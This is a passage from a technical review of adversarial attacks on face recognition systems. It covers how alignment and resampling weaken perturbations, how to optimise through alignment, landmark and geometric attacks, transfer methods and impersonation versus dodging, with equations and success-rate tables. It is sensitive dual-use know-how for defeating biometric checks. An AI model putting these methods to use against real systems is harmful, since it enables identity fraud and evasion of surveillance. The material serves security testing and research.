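The overall loss depends on the set-up and the perturbation budget. The team had given the FaceNet surrogate wrongly normalised input while optimising MI-FGSM. When they repeated the attack with each surrogate's proper preprocessing, the loss fell from 56% of the measured success to 36%. In another run, alignment reduced MI-FGSM's success by 2.7 percentage points at a budget of 8, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. At 8 the attack hardly worked even without alignment, and at 32 it worked so well that most pictures could lose some of the effect and still fall below the threshold.

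### Sampling positions and scale

Resampling changes both where the samples fall and how large the face appears. Parlayıcı and colleagues separated these effects with two further tests.

The half-pixel test shrank the whole photograph as before but moved every sampling position by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels in the photograph. The scale and visible content stayed the same. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5% against IR152, from 47.5% to 3.0% against IRSE50, and from 57.5% to 5.5% against MobileFace. The success rate of the attack that was concentrated on the face fell by at most 3.5 percentage points against any network.

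A person could not see a shift that small. The result means that most of MI-FGSM's effect in the original test came from the perturbation matching one exact set of sampling positions, called the sampling grid.

FaceNet was the exception, with a drop only from 47.5% to 36.5%. It takes inputs of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three networks take 112 by 112, so resizing for FaceNet already sampled the image at different points than resizing for the three surrogates. When the researchers made FaceNet use the 112-pixel grid, the loss from alignment rose from 9.5 to 28.5 percentage points. Some of the apparent transfer between networks therefore comes from shrinking images in the same way.

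Rotating the sampling grid by one degree reduced MI-FGSM's success against the three 112-pixel networks by 31.5 to 36 percentage points. Rotation looked harmless in the table's decomposition probably because the researchers added it after resampling, which had already destroyed the match with the original grid.

The scale test used aligned crops with the face at different sizes, and took the landmarks from the clean photograph so that landmark shift could not affect the results. Against IR152, the concentrated attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the face was at the scale used in optimisation, 71.0% when it was 1.28 times as large, and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times as large. MI-FGSM had already lost its advantage at the original scale because the crop used a new grid, and enlarging the face made little further difference.

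The two attacks behave differently because their perturbations differ in smoothness, as a variant of MI-FGSM shows. The team computed its perturbation on a coarse grid of 128 by 128 values and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, which removes most pixel-to-pixel changes. In this experiment, the half-pixel shift lowered the ordinary version's success rate by 30.0 percentage points and the smooth version's by 4.5. Before the shift, the smooth version was slightly more successful, at 62.9% against 59.3%. With a grid of 64 by 64 values, the shift lowered the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, but the rate before the shift fell to 42.9%.

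Making the perturbation smooth did not remove the loss from scale. Concentrating it on the face did more, reducing the total loss from alignment from 21.7 to 6.9 percentage points at full resolution. The comparison somewhat favours the concentrated perturbation, because the researchers kept the average budget equal and so allowed it twice the peak change at any pixel.

### Larger losses on newer networks

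The four networks date from 2016 to 2019, so Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same altered photographs on three newer ones from the open-source library InsightFace. None of the three had been used as a surrogate.

| Newer network | MI-FGSM, whole photograph | MI-FGSM, aligned | Concentrated attack, whole photograph | Concentrated attack, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 0.6% | 69.0% | 25.8% |
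| MobileFaceNet | 58.9% | 5.9% | 91.3% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-100 | 32.6% | 0.7% | 66.2% | 20.5% |

MI-FGSM lost 90% to 98% of its success, and it still lost 71% to 93% with properly preprocessed surrogates. The concentrated attack had seemed nearly unaffected on the older networks, but it lost more than 60% of its success against two of the newer ones.

The newer networks may differ less from the older ones than these figures suggest. After alignment, an MI-FGSM photograph's similarity to its clean version was higher by 0.21 to 0.26 on the newer networks and by an average of 0.11 on the older ones. But that average combines a rise of 0.22 on IR152, which is within the newer networks' range, with a rise of less than 0.01 on FaceNet.

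The researchers also checked that the loss did not come from their own alignment code. They put 300 MI-FGSM photographs through several front ends and tested them on the newer ResNet-50. The attack succeeded 41.3% of the time with the whole photograph, between 3.0% and 6.3% with four versions of the template, and 3.7% with InsightFace's own detector and aligner. A plain crop to the detector's box, with no alignment, also gave 3.7%, although they had predicted a rate between those for the whole photograph and the aligned crop. Apparently, any front end that enlarges and resamples the face can weaken the attack this way, whether or not it uses landmarks.

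### Optimising through the alignment step

An attacker can avoid much of the loss by including alignment in the optimisation. Instead of shrinking the whole photograph in each round, the attacker aligns and crops it, passes the crop to the surrogate network, and computes how each pixel of the original photograph affects the result. This is possible because bilinear interpolation is differentiable: a small change to a photograph pixel changes the crop in proportion to that pixel's weight. For dodging, with *F* as the surrogate network, the attack becomes

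minimise over δ: cos( *F*(*A*(*x* + δ)), *F*(*A*(*x*)) )

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and no pixel of δ exceeds the budget.

Parlayıcı and colleagues took the detector's landmarks as given instead of differentiating through the detector. They moved the landmarks at random by about 1.5 pixels in each round, because landmarks from MTCNN and RetinaFace differ by 3.24 pixels on average. This also keeps the perturbation from fitting only one grid. In a random half of the rounds, they used the whole photograph so that the result would work with either front end.

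MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6% through the realistic front end, and from 54.8% to 68.2% with the whole photograph. On the newer networks, where the ordinary version had almost completely failed after alignment, the new version succeeded between 38.6% and 62.2% of the time. Success also rose in tests on two commercial services.

For the concentrated attack, resizing the picture at random during optimisation, without any landmarks, gave 6.15 of the 12.22 percentage points that the full method gained. Alignment supplied the rest. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact template. On the newer networks, perturbations optimised with the 112-pixel template kept at least 87% of their gain with other template sizes and a wider crop, and 72% to 78% with a box crop.

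The method is not new. LowKey, the 2021 tool for altering reference photographs, already had detection and alignment inside its objective. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, give a version for a single network. It looks for the altered picture *x*′ that maximises

[ ‖*F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖² ] / ‖*F*(*A*(*x*))‖ − γ · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

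Here *G* blurs the picture slightly, so the perturbation has to work both sharp and blurred. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to a person, and γ sets how much weight the attack gives that difference.

Later researchers mostly dropped alignment from their tests. An attack that fails against a realistic front end may therefore fail only because it was optimised for an unrealistic one. A defender who relies on resampling to remove perturbations should expect an informed attacker to plan for it.

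### Changing the detector or the interpolation

Croft and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the attacker knows the embedding network but not the front end. They used 3,000 celebrity photographs, ArcFace as the network, seven face detectors and four interpolation methods. They cropped each photograph to the detector's box and resized it, but did not align it by landmarks.

The table shows the results of optimising LowKey with MTCNN's crops and testing it with other detectors. Lower similarity to the clean photograph means a stronger attack.

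| Detector in the tested system | Similarity to the clean photograph | Dodging success |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.04 | 98% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94% |
| dlib | 0.56 | 96% |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95% |

The attack was weaker with every other detector. Its success rate does not follow the similarity closely, because each detector had its own threshold, set at a false match rate of 5%. The lowest success rate was 22%, for LowKey perturbations made with MediaPipe or CenterFace and used against a system with OpenCV.

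Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the choice of detector had almost no effect on attack success. MI-FGSM succeeded 24.4% of the time with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace, and the version optimised through alignment succeeded 74.6% and 73.0% of the time. They attribute the difference to alignment. Some detectors draw a tighter box around the face than others, so the size and position of the face in a box crop depend on the detector. Five-point alignment doesn't use the box. It moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the same places whichever detector found them.

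The explanation is convincing, but the comparison is a weak test of it because MTCNN and RetinaFace were among the most similar detectors in Croft and colleagues' study. Even without alignment, LowKey kept a 99% success rate there when moved from one to the other. A better test would align crops from detectors that differ greatly, such as MTCNN and dlib.

Differences between the two detectors' boxes also explain only part of the weakening that Croft and colleagues saw. For attacks made with CenterFace, the overlap between the boxes accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

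The interpolation method made little difference in their tests. LowKey's similarity to the clean photograph stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for every combination of methods. MI-FGSM did fail when they optimised it with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel instead of averaging. But it failed even when the tested system used the same method, so a mismatch was not the cause. These results are compatible with the large resampling loss that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured. Changing the interpolation method changes how the system weights the pixels around each sampling position, whereas changing the crop moves the positions.

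The two studies also disagree about what happens when the perturbation disturbs the detector. Croft and colleagues at first reused the clean photograph's box for the altered one. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered photograph, the new box and the old one had an intersection over union of 94% for LowKey. That small shift weakened the attack, raising the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, whereas a landmark shift slightly strengthened the attack in the study by Parlayıcı and colleagues. Croft and colleagues had optimised their perturbations for one exact crop, so moving the crop misaligned them with it. Parlayıcı and colleagues had optimised theirs on the whole photograph, so there was no such alignment to lose, and the misplaced face only made recognition harder.

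As a remedy, Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's objective over nine front ends in each round, five with different detectors and four with random resizing. LowKey's success with OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. The detectors used for optimisation and testing came from the same software library, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with an unfamiliar detector.

### Attacks on the landmarks

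The landmark shift was a side effect in all these experiments. An attacker can also target the landmarks directly, either by making the landmark detector misplace them on an unchanged face or by changing the shape of the face in the picture.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Landmark Breaker*, misplaced them. They attacked networks that mark dozens of points on a face. For each point, such a network produces a heat map of where the point is likely to be, then takes the peak as its location. If *h*ᵢ is the heat map for point *i* on the clean picture and *ĥ*ᵢ the one on the altered picture, the attack makes the two as dissimilar as it can:

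minimise over δ: Σ cos(*h*ᵢ, *ĥ*ᵢ), with no pixel changed by more than 15

The usual measure of success is the normalised mean error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true points divided by a reference length, such as the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. Researchers commonly count an error above 10% as a failure, according to *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (Khabarlak and Koriashkina, 2021). Landmark Breaker raised the error on three networks from 0–9% to 87–92%, which puts a typical point nearly the full distance between the eyes from its true place. By comparison, the accidental shift of 2.56 pixels in Parlayıcı and colleagues' experiment was about 4% of that distance.

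The attacker had full access to the landmark network in each case. A perturbation made for one of the three networks had almost no effect on the other two, whose error stayed at or below 9%. Two techniques that improve transfer between image classifiers did not help. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the error on one network from 87% to 24%, but the error on the other two stayed high.

Sun and colleagues wanted to spoil deepfakes, which also depend on aligned faces, and did not test their method on face recognition. An error that large would probably produce a useless crop and so let the attacker dodge recognition. It would not suit impersonation, which needs a crop that the network can still match to the victim. The method would also need changes to work on MTCNN, which predicts the coordinates of its five landmarks directly and so has no heat maps to attack.

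Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, changed the face itself. They located 68 landmarks, computed how moving each one would affect the recognition network, and shifted them in the most damaging direction. They then warped the picture smoothly so that the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw followed their landmarks. If *P* is the set of original positions and *f* the set of displacements, each round updates

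*f* ← *f* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*P* + *f*))

where *L* is the network's classification error minus a penalty for large displacements, and ε is the step size.

The attack changed the network's answer for 99.86% of pictures, taking about an eighth of a second per picture. Moving only the nose succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for moving only the jaw. Unlimited movement can visibly distort a face, so a second version of the attack shifts and resizes whole features. It succeeded 99.96% of the time.

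These rates do not carry over to a system with a gallery and a threshold. Dabouei and colleagues had full access to a classifier with a fixed list of about 10,000 people, and they counted any wrong name as a success. They also do not describe realigning the face after the warp, which a deployed system would do. Realignment would cancel any part of the warp that moves, turns or resizes the whole face, but not a longer nose or a wider gap between the eyes relative to the mouth, because a similarity transform keeps proportions. Some of the effect should therefore survive, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

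A tester can tell the two kinds of attack apart by running a second, unrelated landmark detector. If the perturbation only misleads the first detector, the second should still find the landmarks in their original places, because such attacks transfer poorly. If the face itself has been warped, both detectors should find the landmarks in their new positions. For an unwarped face, the tester can also align the altered picture using the clean picture's landmarks. If the system then recognises the person, the attack worked by moving the crop. If it doesn't, the changed pixels are enough to defeat the embedding network.

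## Feature extraction and how a perturbation moves the feature vector

Whatever remains of a perturbation after alignment reaches the embedding network. This network turns the 37,632 colour values of a 112 by 112 pixel crop into a vector of a few hundred numbers. An attacker looks for small pixel changes that move this vector.

### How training groups pictures of one person

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google on triplets of pictures. Each triplet has an anchor *a*, a positive *p* showing the same person, and a negative *n* showing somebody else. The network *f* should place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative, by at least a margin α:

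‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + α < ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖²

The triplet loss adds up how far the triplets fall short of this:

*L* = Σ max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + α)

Schroff and colleagues set the margin α to 0.2. If the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative are 0.5 and 0.6, the triplet adds 0.1 to the loss. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, it adds nothing. The network learns nothing from such triplets, and most random triplets are like this, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. But the hardest negatives can make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same output. The team therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin. With 100 to 200 million training pictures of about 8 million people, FaceNet scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the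 Wild (LFW).

The number of possible triplets explodes as the training set grows. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, avoided them by training the network as a classifier on a fixed list of people. The last layer of such a classifier holds one vector per person, which acts as a centre for that person's pictures. ArcFace scales both the centres and the embeddings to length 1. The score for person *j* then depends only on θⱼ, the angle between the embedding and that person's centre. For a picture of person *y*, the loss is

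*L* = −log [ exp(*k* cos(θ_y + *m*)) / ( exp(*k* cos(θ_y + *m*)) + Σ exp(*k* cos θⱼ) ) ], with the sum over everyone except *y*

The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right person. The angular margin *m* (0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees) is added to make the task harder. Suppose an embedding is 40 degrees from its own centre and 50 degrees from someone else's. An ordinary classifier would get this picture right. ArcFace adds 29 degrees to the first angle during training, so the picture counts as wrong until its embedding is within about 21 degrees of its own centre. This pulls each person's embeddings into a tight group and leaves gaps between the groups.

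The factor *k*, set to 64, makes up for the narrow range of cosines. Without it, with the 85,000 people in one of the training sets, a picture whose feature vector lay exactly on its own centre and at right angles to all the others would be assigned to the correct person with a probability of only about 0.003%, even before the margin is applied.

FaceNet also scales its embeddings to length 1. Every embedding therefore lies on the surface of a sphere, in 128 dimensions for FaceNet and 512 for ArcFace, and only its direction carries information. A perturbation that weakens every feature by 20% has no effect, because the scaling undoes it.

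### Why attacks target the embedding

After training, Deng and colleagues discarded the layer that holds the class centres. They also removed people who appeared in both the training and test data, so that the tests would measure how well the network places people it hasn't seen. The employee at the office door wasn't in the training data either, so she has no class label for an attacker to change.

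An attacker could still attack the discarded classifier and hope that the embedding moves as a side effect. Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020), in *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, compared this with attacking the embedding directly. They used a network trained on 8,631 people and stored each person's average embedding as a gallery. Several attacks on the class label changed the classifier's output every time or nearly every time, yet they concluded that attacks on the embedding were much more dangerous to the recognition system. If anything, the comparison favored the label attacks, because everyone in the gallery was also in the training set, which is the only situation in which such attacks are possible.

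### The two objectives

As before, *F* is the embedding network, *x* the attacker's picture and δ the perturbation. The cosine similarity of two vectors is cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With *g*ₐ as the attacker's own record and *g*ᵥ as the victim's, the objectives are

- Dodging: minimise cos( *F*(*x* + δ), *g*ₐ )
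- Impersonation: maximise cos( *F*(*x* + δ), *g*ᵥ )

with no pixel value changed by more than ε. A realistic attack also puts the alignment step inside *F*.

The attacker rarely has the stored record, so they usually compute an embedding from another photograph of the same person. For dodging, this photograph should differ from *x*. The similarity between *x* and itself is exactly 1, the maximum, and the gradient there is zero. An attack that starts there has no direction to move in until something else, such as a small random change, alters the image.

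### One signed step

Write *c*(*x*) for the similarity that a dodging attack wants to lower. For a small perturbation, calculus gives the approximation

*c*(*x* + δ) ≈ *c*(*x*) + Σ δᵢ · ∂*c*/∂*x*ᵢ

Each term in the sum involves one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. Where the derivative is positive, the best choice within the budget is −ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is +ε. All the choices together are

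δ = −ε · sign(∇*c*(*x*))

This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. For impersonation, the attacker uses the similarity to the victim's record and reverses the sign. The predicted change in similarity is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in similarity.

A toy network with four pixels shows the calculation. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all start at 0.5. The network computes two features:

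*z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄

*z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄

The enrolled vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.6. The original picture gives *z* = (1, 1), whose cosine with the enrolled vector is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so the system accepts the picture.

Raising *z*₁ turns the vector towards the enrolled one and raising *z*₂ turns it away, both with a strength of 0.354 per unit at this point. Pixels 1 and 3 raise both features equally, so the two effects cancel and the derivatives for these pixels are zero. Pixel 2 raises *z*₁ and lowers *z*₂, which gives a derivative of 0.707. Pixel 4 does the reverse, so its derivative is −0.707.

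With a budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers pixel 2 to 0.4 and raises pixel 4 to 0.6. The features become (0.8, 1.2) and the cosine falls to 0.8/√2.08 = 0.555, so the system no longer accepts the picture. The approximation gave 0.566. The error is small here because the toy features are simple sums, but in a deep network the gradient can change considerably over a single large step.

### Repeated steps and momentum

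Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step. Each step has a size α, often much smaller than the budget, and a projection Π then clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ − α · sign(∇*c*(*x*ₜ)) )

In the toy case, the gradient after the first step is (0.16, 0.80, 0.16, −0.80). The entries for pixels 1 and 3 are now nonzero because the two features are no longer equal. A second step of 0.1 would move all four pixels, but the projection holds pixels 2 and 4 at their limits.

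| Picture | Pixels | Features | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.707 |
| After one step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.555 |
| After two steps | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.514 |

The second step lowered the similarity further without using a larger budget.

*Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) compared the two attacks, each with full access to a pretrained network. The system compared aligned crops by cosine similarity, using a threshold chosen on separate validation data. The largest perturbation allowed was 0.010, which is about 2.5 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PGD had the stronger effect, as expected. Making two different people match was easier than making two pictures of one person fail to match.

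In verification, dodging and impersonation both have to move one score across one threshold, so which is easier depends a good deal on how far away the score starts. If pictures of the same person usually score far above the threshold and strangers score only a little below it, impersonation needs a smaller change in score. The usual view that dodging is easier is based on classifiers, where any wrong label is enough for dodging to succeed.

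A third method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. Dong and colleagues published it in 2018 to make attacks work on unfamiliar networks. It keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

*v*ₜ₊₁ = μ*v*ₜ + ∇*c*(*x*ₜ) / ‖∇*c*(*x*ₜ)‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ − α · sign(*v*ₜ₊₁) )

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and dividing by it puts all gradients on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the past total carries over. A derivative that keeps the same sign in every round builds up, while one that keeps switching sign mostly cancels out. The hope is that the steady directions reflect something most networks use to recognise a face, and that the erratic ones are quirks of the network under attack.

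### Cosine or Euclidean distance

An attacker could use the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between embeddings instead of their cosine. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues tried both in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) and found almost no difference.

Their success figures measure attacks on FIVA, a system that hides people's identities by replacing their faces with synthetic ones. FIVA uses ArcFace to compute an embedding of the real face, then picks a fake identity some distance from it. If a perturbation shifts the embedding, the fake identity may end up close to the real person. The figures give the share of faces that still matched their true identity after replacement, so they are not ordinary dodging or impersonation rates. Each figure is an average over ten attacks, some of which imitate snow or fog, and six recognition networks. The researchers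 judged the strength of each attack partly by eye, so there is no common pixel budget.

The table shows the results at a false match rate of 0.1%. Without an attack, the share was 0.17%.

| Network used to compute the attack | Cosine objective | Euclidean objective |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (white-box) | 20.09% | 20.04% |
| ElasticFace | 8.92% | 8.81% |
| CosFace | 8.49% | 8.40% |
| AdaFace | 7.35% | 7.30% |
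| MagFace | 4.25% | 4.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained on everyday objects | 1.83% | 1.78% |
| FaceNet | 1.74% | 1.69% |

The cosine objective was ahead in every row of the table, but never by more than 0.11 percentage points. Rosberg and colleagues say that an attack is slightly more effective when its objective uses the same measure as the target. They may be right, but the difference is too small to matter to an attacker or a tester, and the table includes no estimate of random variation.

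A large difference would have been surprising, because cosine and Euclidean distance always rank matches in the same order for vectors of length 1. Their gradients also have the same sign at every pixel, so a signed-gradient attack takes identical steps with either distance if it starts from the same point.

### Making a perturbation transfer

In the same table, results differ far more between rows than between columns. Without access to ArcFace, an attacker using the best surrogate did less than half as well as one with access, and an attacker using the worst did hardly better than no attack. FaceNet was no more useful as a surrogate than a network that had never learned to recognise faces. Rosberg and colleagues suggest that surrogates work better when their embeddings are arranged like the target's. ArcFace and the four better surrogates all use angle-based training methods, and FaceNet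 does not. But FaceNet is also an older design, and its training differs in other ways, so the cause can't be identified from the table.

A perturbation transfers if it exploits features that the surrogate and the target share. Gradient steps also fit the perturbation to details specific to the surrogate, which doesn't help against another network. Methods for improving transfer mostly try to prevent this overfitting.

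#### Surrogate ensembles

With several surrogates *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, the attacker optimises the average similarity:

maximise over δ: (1/*n*) Σ cos( *F*ₖ(*x* + δ), *F*ₖ(*x*ᵥ) )

where *x*ᵥ is a photograph of the victim. A change that fools only one network adds little to the average.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), which builds an ensemble from a single surrogate network. DPA trains the surrogate twice, once from its published parameters and once from random ones, and saves copies at intervals during training. It then attacks all the copies together. In each round, it shifts the copies' internal features against the attack, so that the perturbation has to overcome this shift.

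The table gives impersonation success on LFW with MobileFace as the surrogate. The attack could change each pixel by at most 10 out of 255, and each target's threshold gave a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| MobileFace with random changes to the input | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Original network and the two fully retrained copies | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
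| All saved copies | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| All saved copies, with resistance (full DPA) | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Using surrogate copies saved midway through training roughly doubled the attack's success against FaceNet. These copies are presumably worse at recognising faces than the fully trained ones, so variety among surrogates seems to matter more than the quality of each one.

IRSE50 is a poor test of transfer from MobileFace, since even the plain attack fools it three times out of four. Any method would look good in a paper that reported only this pair. Success also depends on the surrogate. With FaceNet, full DPA succeeded only 42.6% of the time against IR152, 65.0% against IRSE50 and 56.9% against MobileFace. These rates are for the embedding network, and resampling in a realistic front end may reduce them.

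#### Input variation

A method that takes less computation changes the surrogate's input at random in every round, for example by resizing the picture slightly. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the picture, which has a similar effect to using many networks. DI, a method of this type, more than tripled attack success against IR152 and FaceNet (second row of the table).

No single way of varying the input image works best in every case. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Its success rate against IR152 was 5.4% when MobileFace was the surrogate, barely better than the plain attack, but 28.6% when FaceNet was the surrogate, ahead of DI at 18.6%.

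#### Low-frequency perturbations

Low-frequency perturbations, which are smooth, survived a half-pixel shift in Parlayıcı and colleagues' alignment experiments. Blurring is another reason to prefer them. When Rosberg and colleagues slightly blurred pictures before passing them to ArcFace, the share of faces that still matched their true identity fell to almost zero at the strictest threshold.

An attack can produce a smooth perturbation by blurring the gradient before taking its sign. TI-DIM (2019) combines this blurring with input variation. *Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation, uses TI-DIM as a baseline and tests each attack on four networks and two sets of photographs. TI-DIM's success rate averaged 41.4%, but ranged from about 13% against FaceNet to 64% against IRSE50.

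The study also reports how often unaltered photographs matched the victim, which many papers leave out. The average was 4.3%. For MobileFace on one set of photographs, the rate was 13.6% without an attack and 51.3% with TI-DIM, so about a quarter of the attack's apparent success there was already present in the unaltered photographs.

Another way is to build the perturbation out of smooth pieces. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) assembled a grey, symmetrical forehead patch from soft round blobs. They added the blobs one at a time, using about 10,000 queries to ArcFace and relying only on its similarity scores, not gradients. The patch also fooled FaceNet, which was not used to make it. The patch lowers the wearer's similarity to their own record, so it is suited to dodging, not impersonation.

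#### Make-up and facial attributes

Generative methods drop the pixel budget. A generator *G*, such as a diffusion model, produces a face from an internal code *w*, and the attacker changes the code instead of the pixels. In outline, the objective is

maximise over *w*: (1/*n*) Σ cos( *F*ₖ(*G*(*w*)), *F*ₖ(*x*ᵥ) ) − λ · *D*(*G*(*w*), *x*)

where *D* measures how far the result departs from the original photograph and λ sets how much that counts. Because the generator produces natural-looking faces, the change appears as lipstick, eye shadow or a different facial attribute instead of noise. Adv-TGD works along these lines. A text prompt guides a diffusion model, and three surrogate networks steer its internal code towards the victim before the result goes to a fourth network.

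Changes such as make-up cover whole regions of the face, so they ought to survive resampling better than noise does. But a success rate for make-up cannot be compared directly with one for a perturbation budget of 10, so Zhou and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparisons. A generator with enough freedom could draw the victim's face, so a fair report has to show how much the result still looks like the attacker.

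*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes ImU, an attack that uses lipstick to impersonate another person, in its review of earlier work. When the attacker knows the network, ImU finds the make-up design by gradient descent. Otherwise, it uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and selects candidate designs. According to the review, adversarial make-up designed on a screen has proved difficult to carry over to the real world.

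### Impersonation without dodging

A classifier that labels Alice's picture "Bob" no longer labels it "Alice". But a system that compares embeddings decides separately whether the picture matches each record, so the same picture can match both Alice's record and Bob's.

In the toy case, suppose Alice's record is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). The original picture, with features (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each record, so it matches both people at a threshold of 0.6.

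A threshold of 0.6 accepts any embedding within 53 degrees of a record, and Alice's and Bob's records are 90 degrees apart. As an attack turns Alice's embedding from her record towards Bob's, the picture starts to match Bob at 37 degrees and still matches Alice until 53. A picture can match both people whenever the accepted angle is more than half the angle between their records. Real thresholds can be much looser than 0.6. For ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.1%, Rosberg and colleagues accepted distances below 0.76. If these are cosine distances, they accepted similarities above 0.24, or angles of up to 76 degrees.

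*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team as the DPA study, measured how often pictures altered for impersonation no longer matched the attacker. The table shows this share for the DI attack on LFW, again with a budget of 10 and a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Surrogate | Target: IR152 | Target: FaceNet | Target: MobileFace |
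|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 95.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 5.3% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| MobileFace | 2.2% | 18.2% | 99.2% |

In the white-box results, on the diagonal, the impersonation attack nearly always achieved dodging too. The attacker can keep turning the embedding for all 200 rounds, long after the victim's record first matches. On an unfamiliar network, the dodging rate fell sharply. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to decision boundaries lying in different positions on different networks. A perturbation that crosses both the attacker's and the victim's boundaries on the surrogate may cross only the victim's on the target.

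With MobileFace as the surrogate, impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average against the other networks. The DPA study used the same attack and settings and reports 18.4% for IR152 and 32.9% for FaceNet, which have the same average. If the two runs are comparable, at most 12% of the successful impersonations against IR152 and at most 55% of those against FaceNet can also have succeeded at dodging.

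This matters when a system searches a gallery that also contains the impostor, because the search may return the impostor's name along with the victim's. It doesn't matter to an impostor using a banking app, because the app compares the picture only with the victim's record.

One remedy is to optimise a weighted sum of both objectives, although they then compete for the same pixels. Zhou and colleagues' method, Adv-Pruning, starts from such a combined attack, resets the pixels it has changed least to their original values, and reuses them for changes that favour dodging. With MobileFace as the surrogate, this raised the dodging rate against IR152 from 2.2% to 7.3%, so more than nine in ten of the altered pictures still matched the attacker. Against FaceNet, the rate rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. Average impersonation success stayed about the same, at 26.6%.

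## Matching against the gallery

Whether a perturbed picture changes the system's answer depends on how far its embedding has moved, what the threshold is, how many people are enrolled and how the system combines several photographs of one person.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is closely related to their Euclidean distance, *d* = ‖*u* − *v*‖. Multiplying out the square of the distance gives

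*d*² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2 *u* · *v*

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and *u* · *v* is the cosine, so

*d*² = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*)

A cosine of 1 corresponds to a distance of 0, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of about 1.41. Because the distance always falls as the cosine rises, the two rank the gallery identically, and every threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

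A threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure it uses. Some papers use the cosine distance, 1 − cos, while FaceNet uses the squared Euclidean distance, *d*². Rosberg and colleagues' threshold of 0.76 corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.24 if it is a cosine distance, 0.62 if it is a squared Euclidean distance, and 0.71 if it is a plain Euclidean distance.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank candidates differently when the vectors differ in length. For a probe (1, 0), the record (3, 0) has a higher cosine similarity than the record (0.6, 0.8), 1 against 0.6, because it points in the same direction as the probe. But the second record is closer to the probe, at a distance of about 0.89 against 2.

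This can happen if a system averages several embeddings of a person and does not rescale the result to length 1. For example, the average of two unit vectors 60 degrees apart has a length of 0.87. A stranger's probe at right angles to that record is 1.32 away from it, compared with 1.41 for a record of length 1. With Euclidean distance, people whose photographs vary a lot would then be falsely matched more often.

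### Setting a threshold

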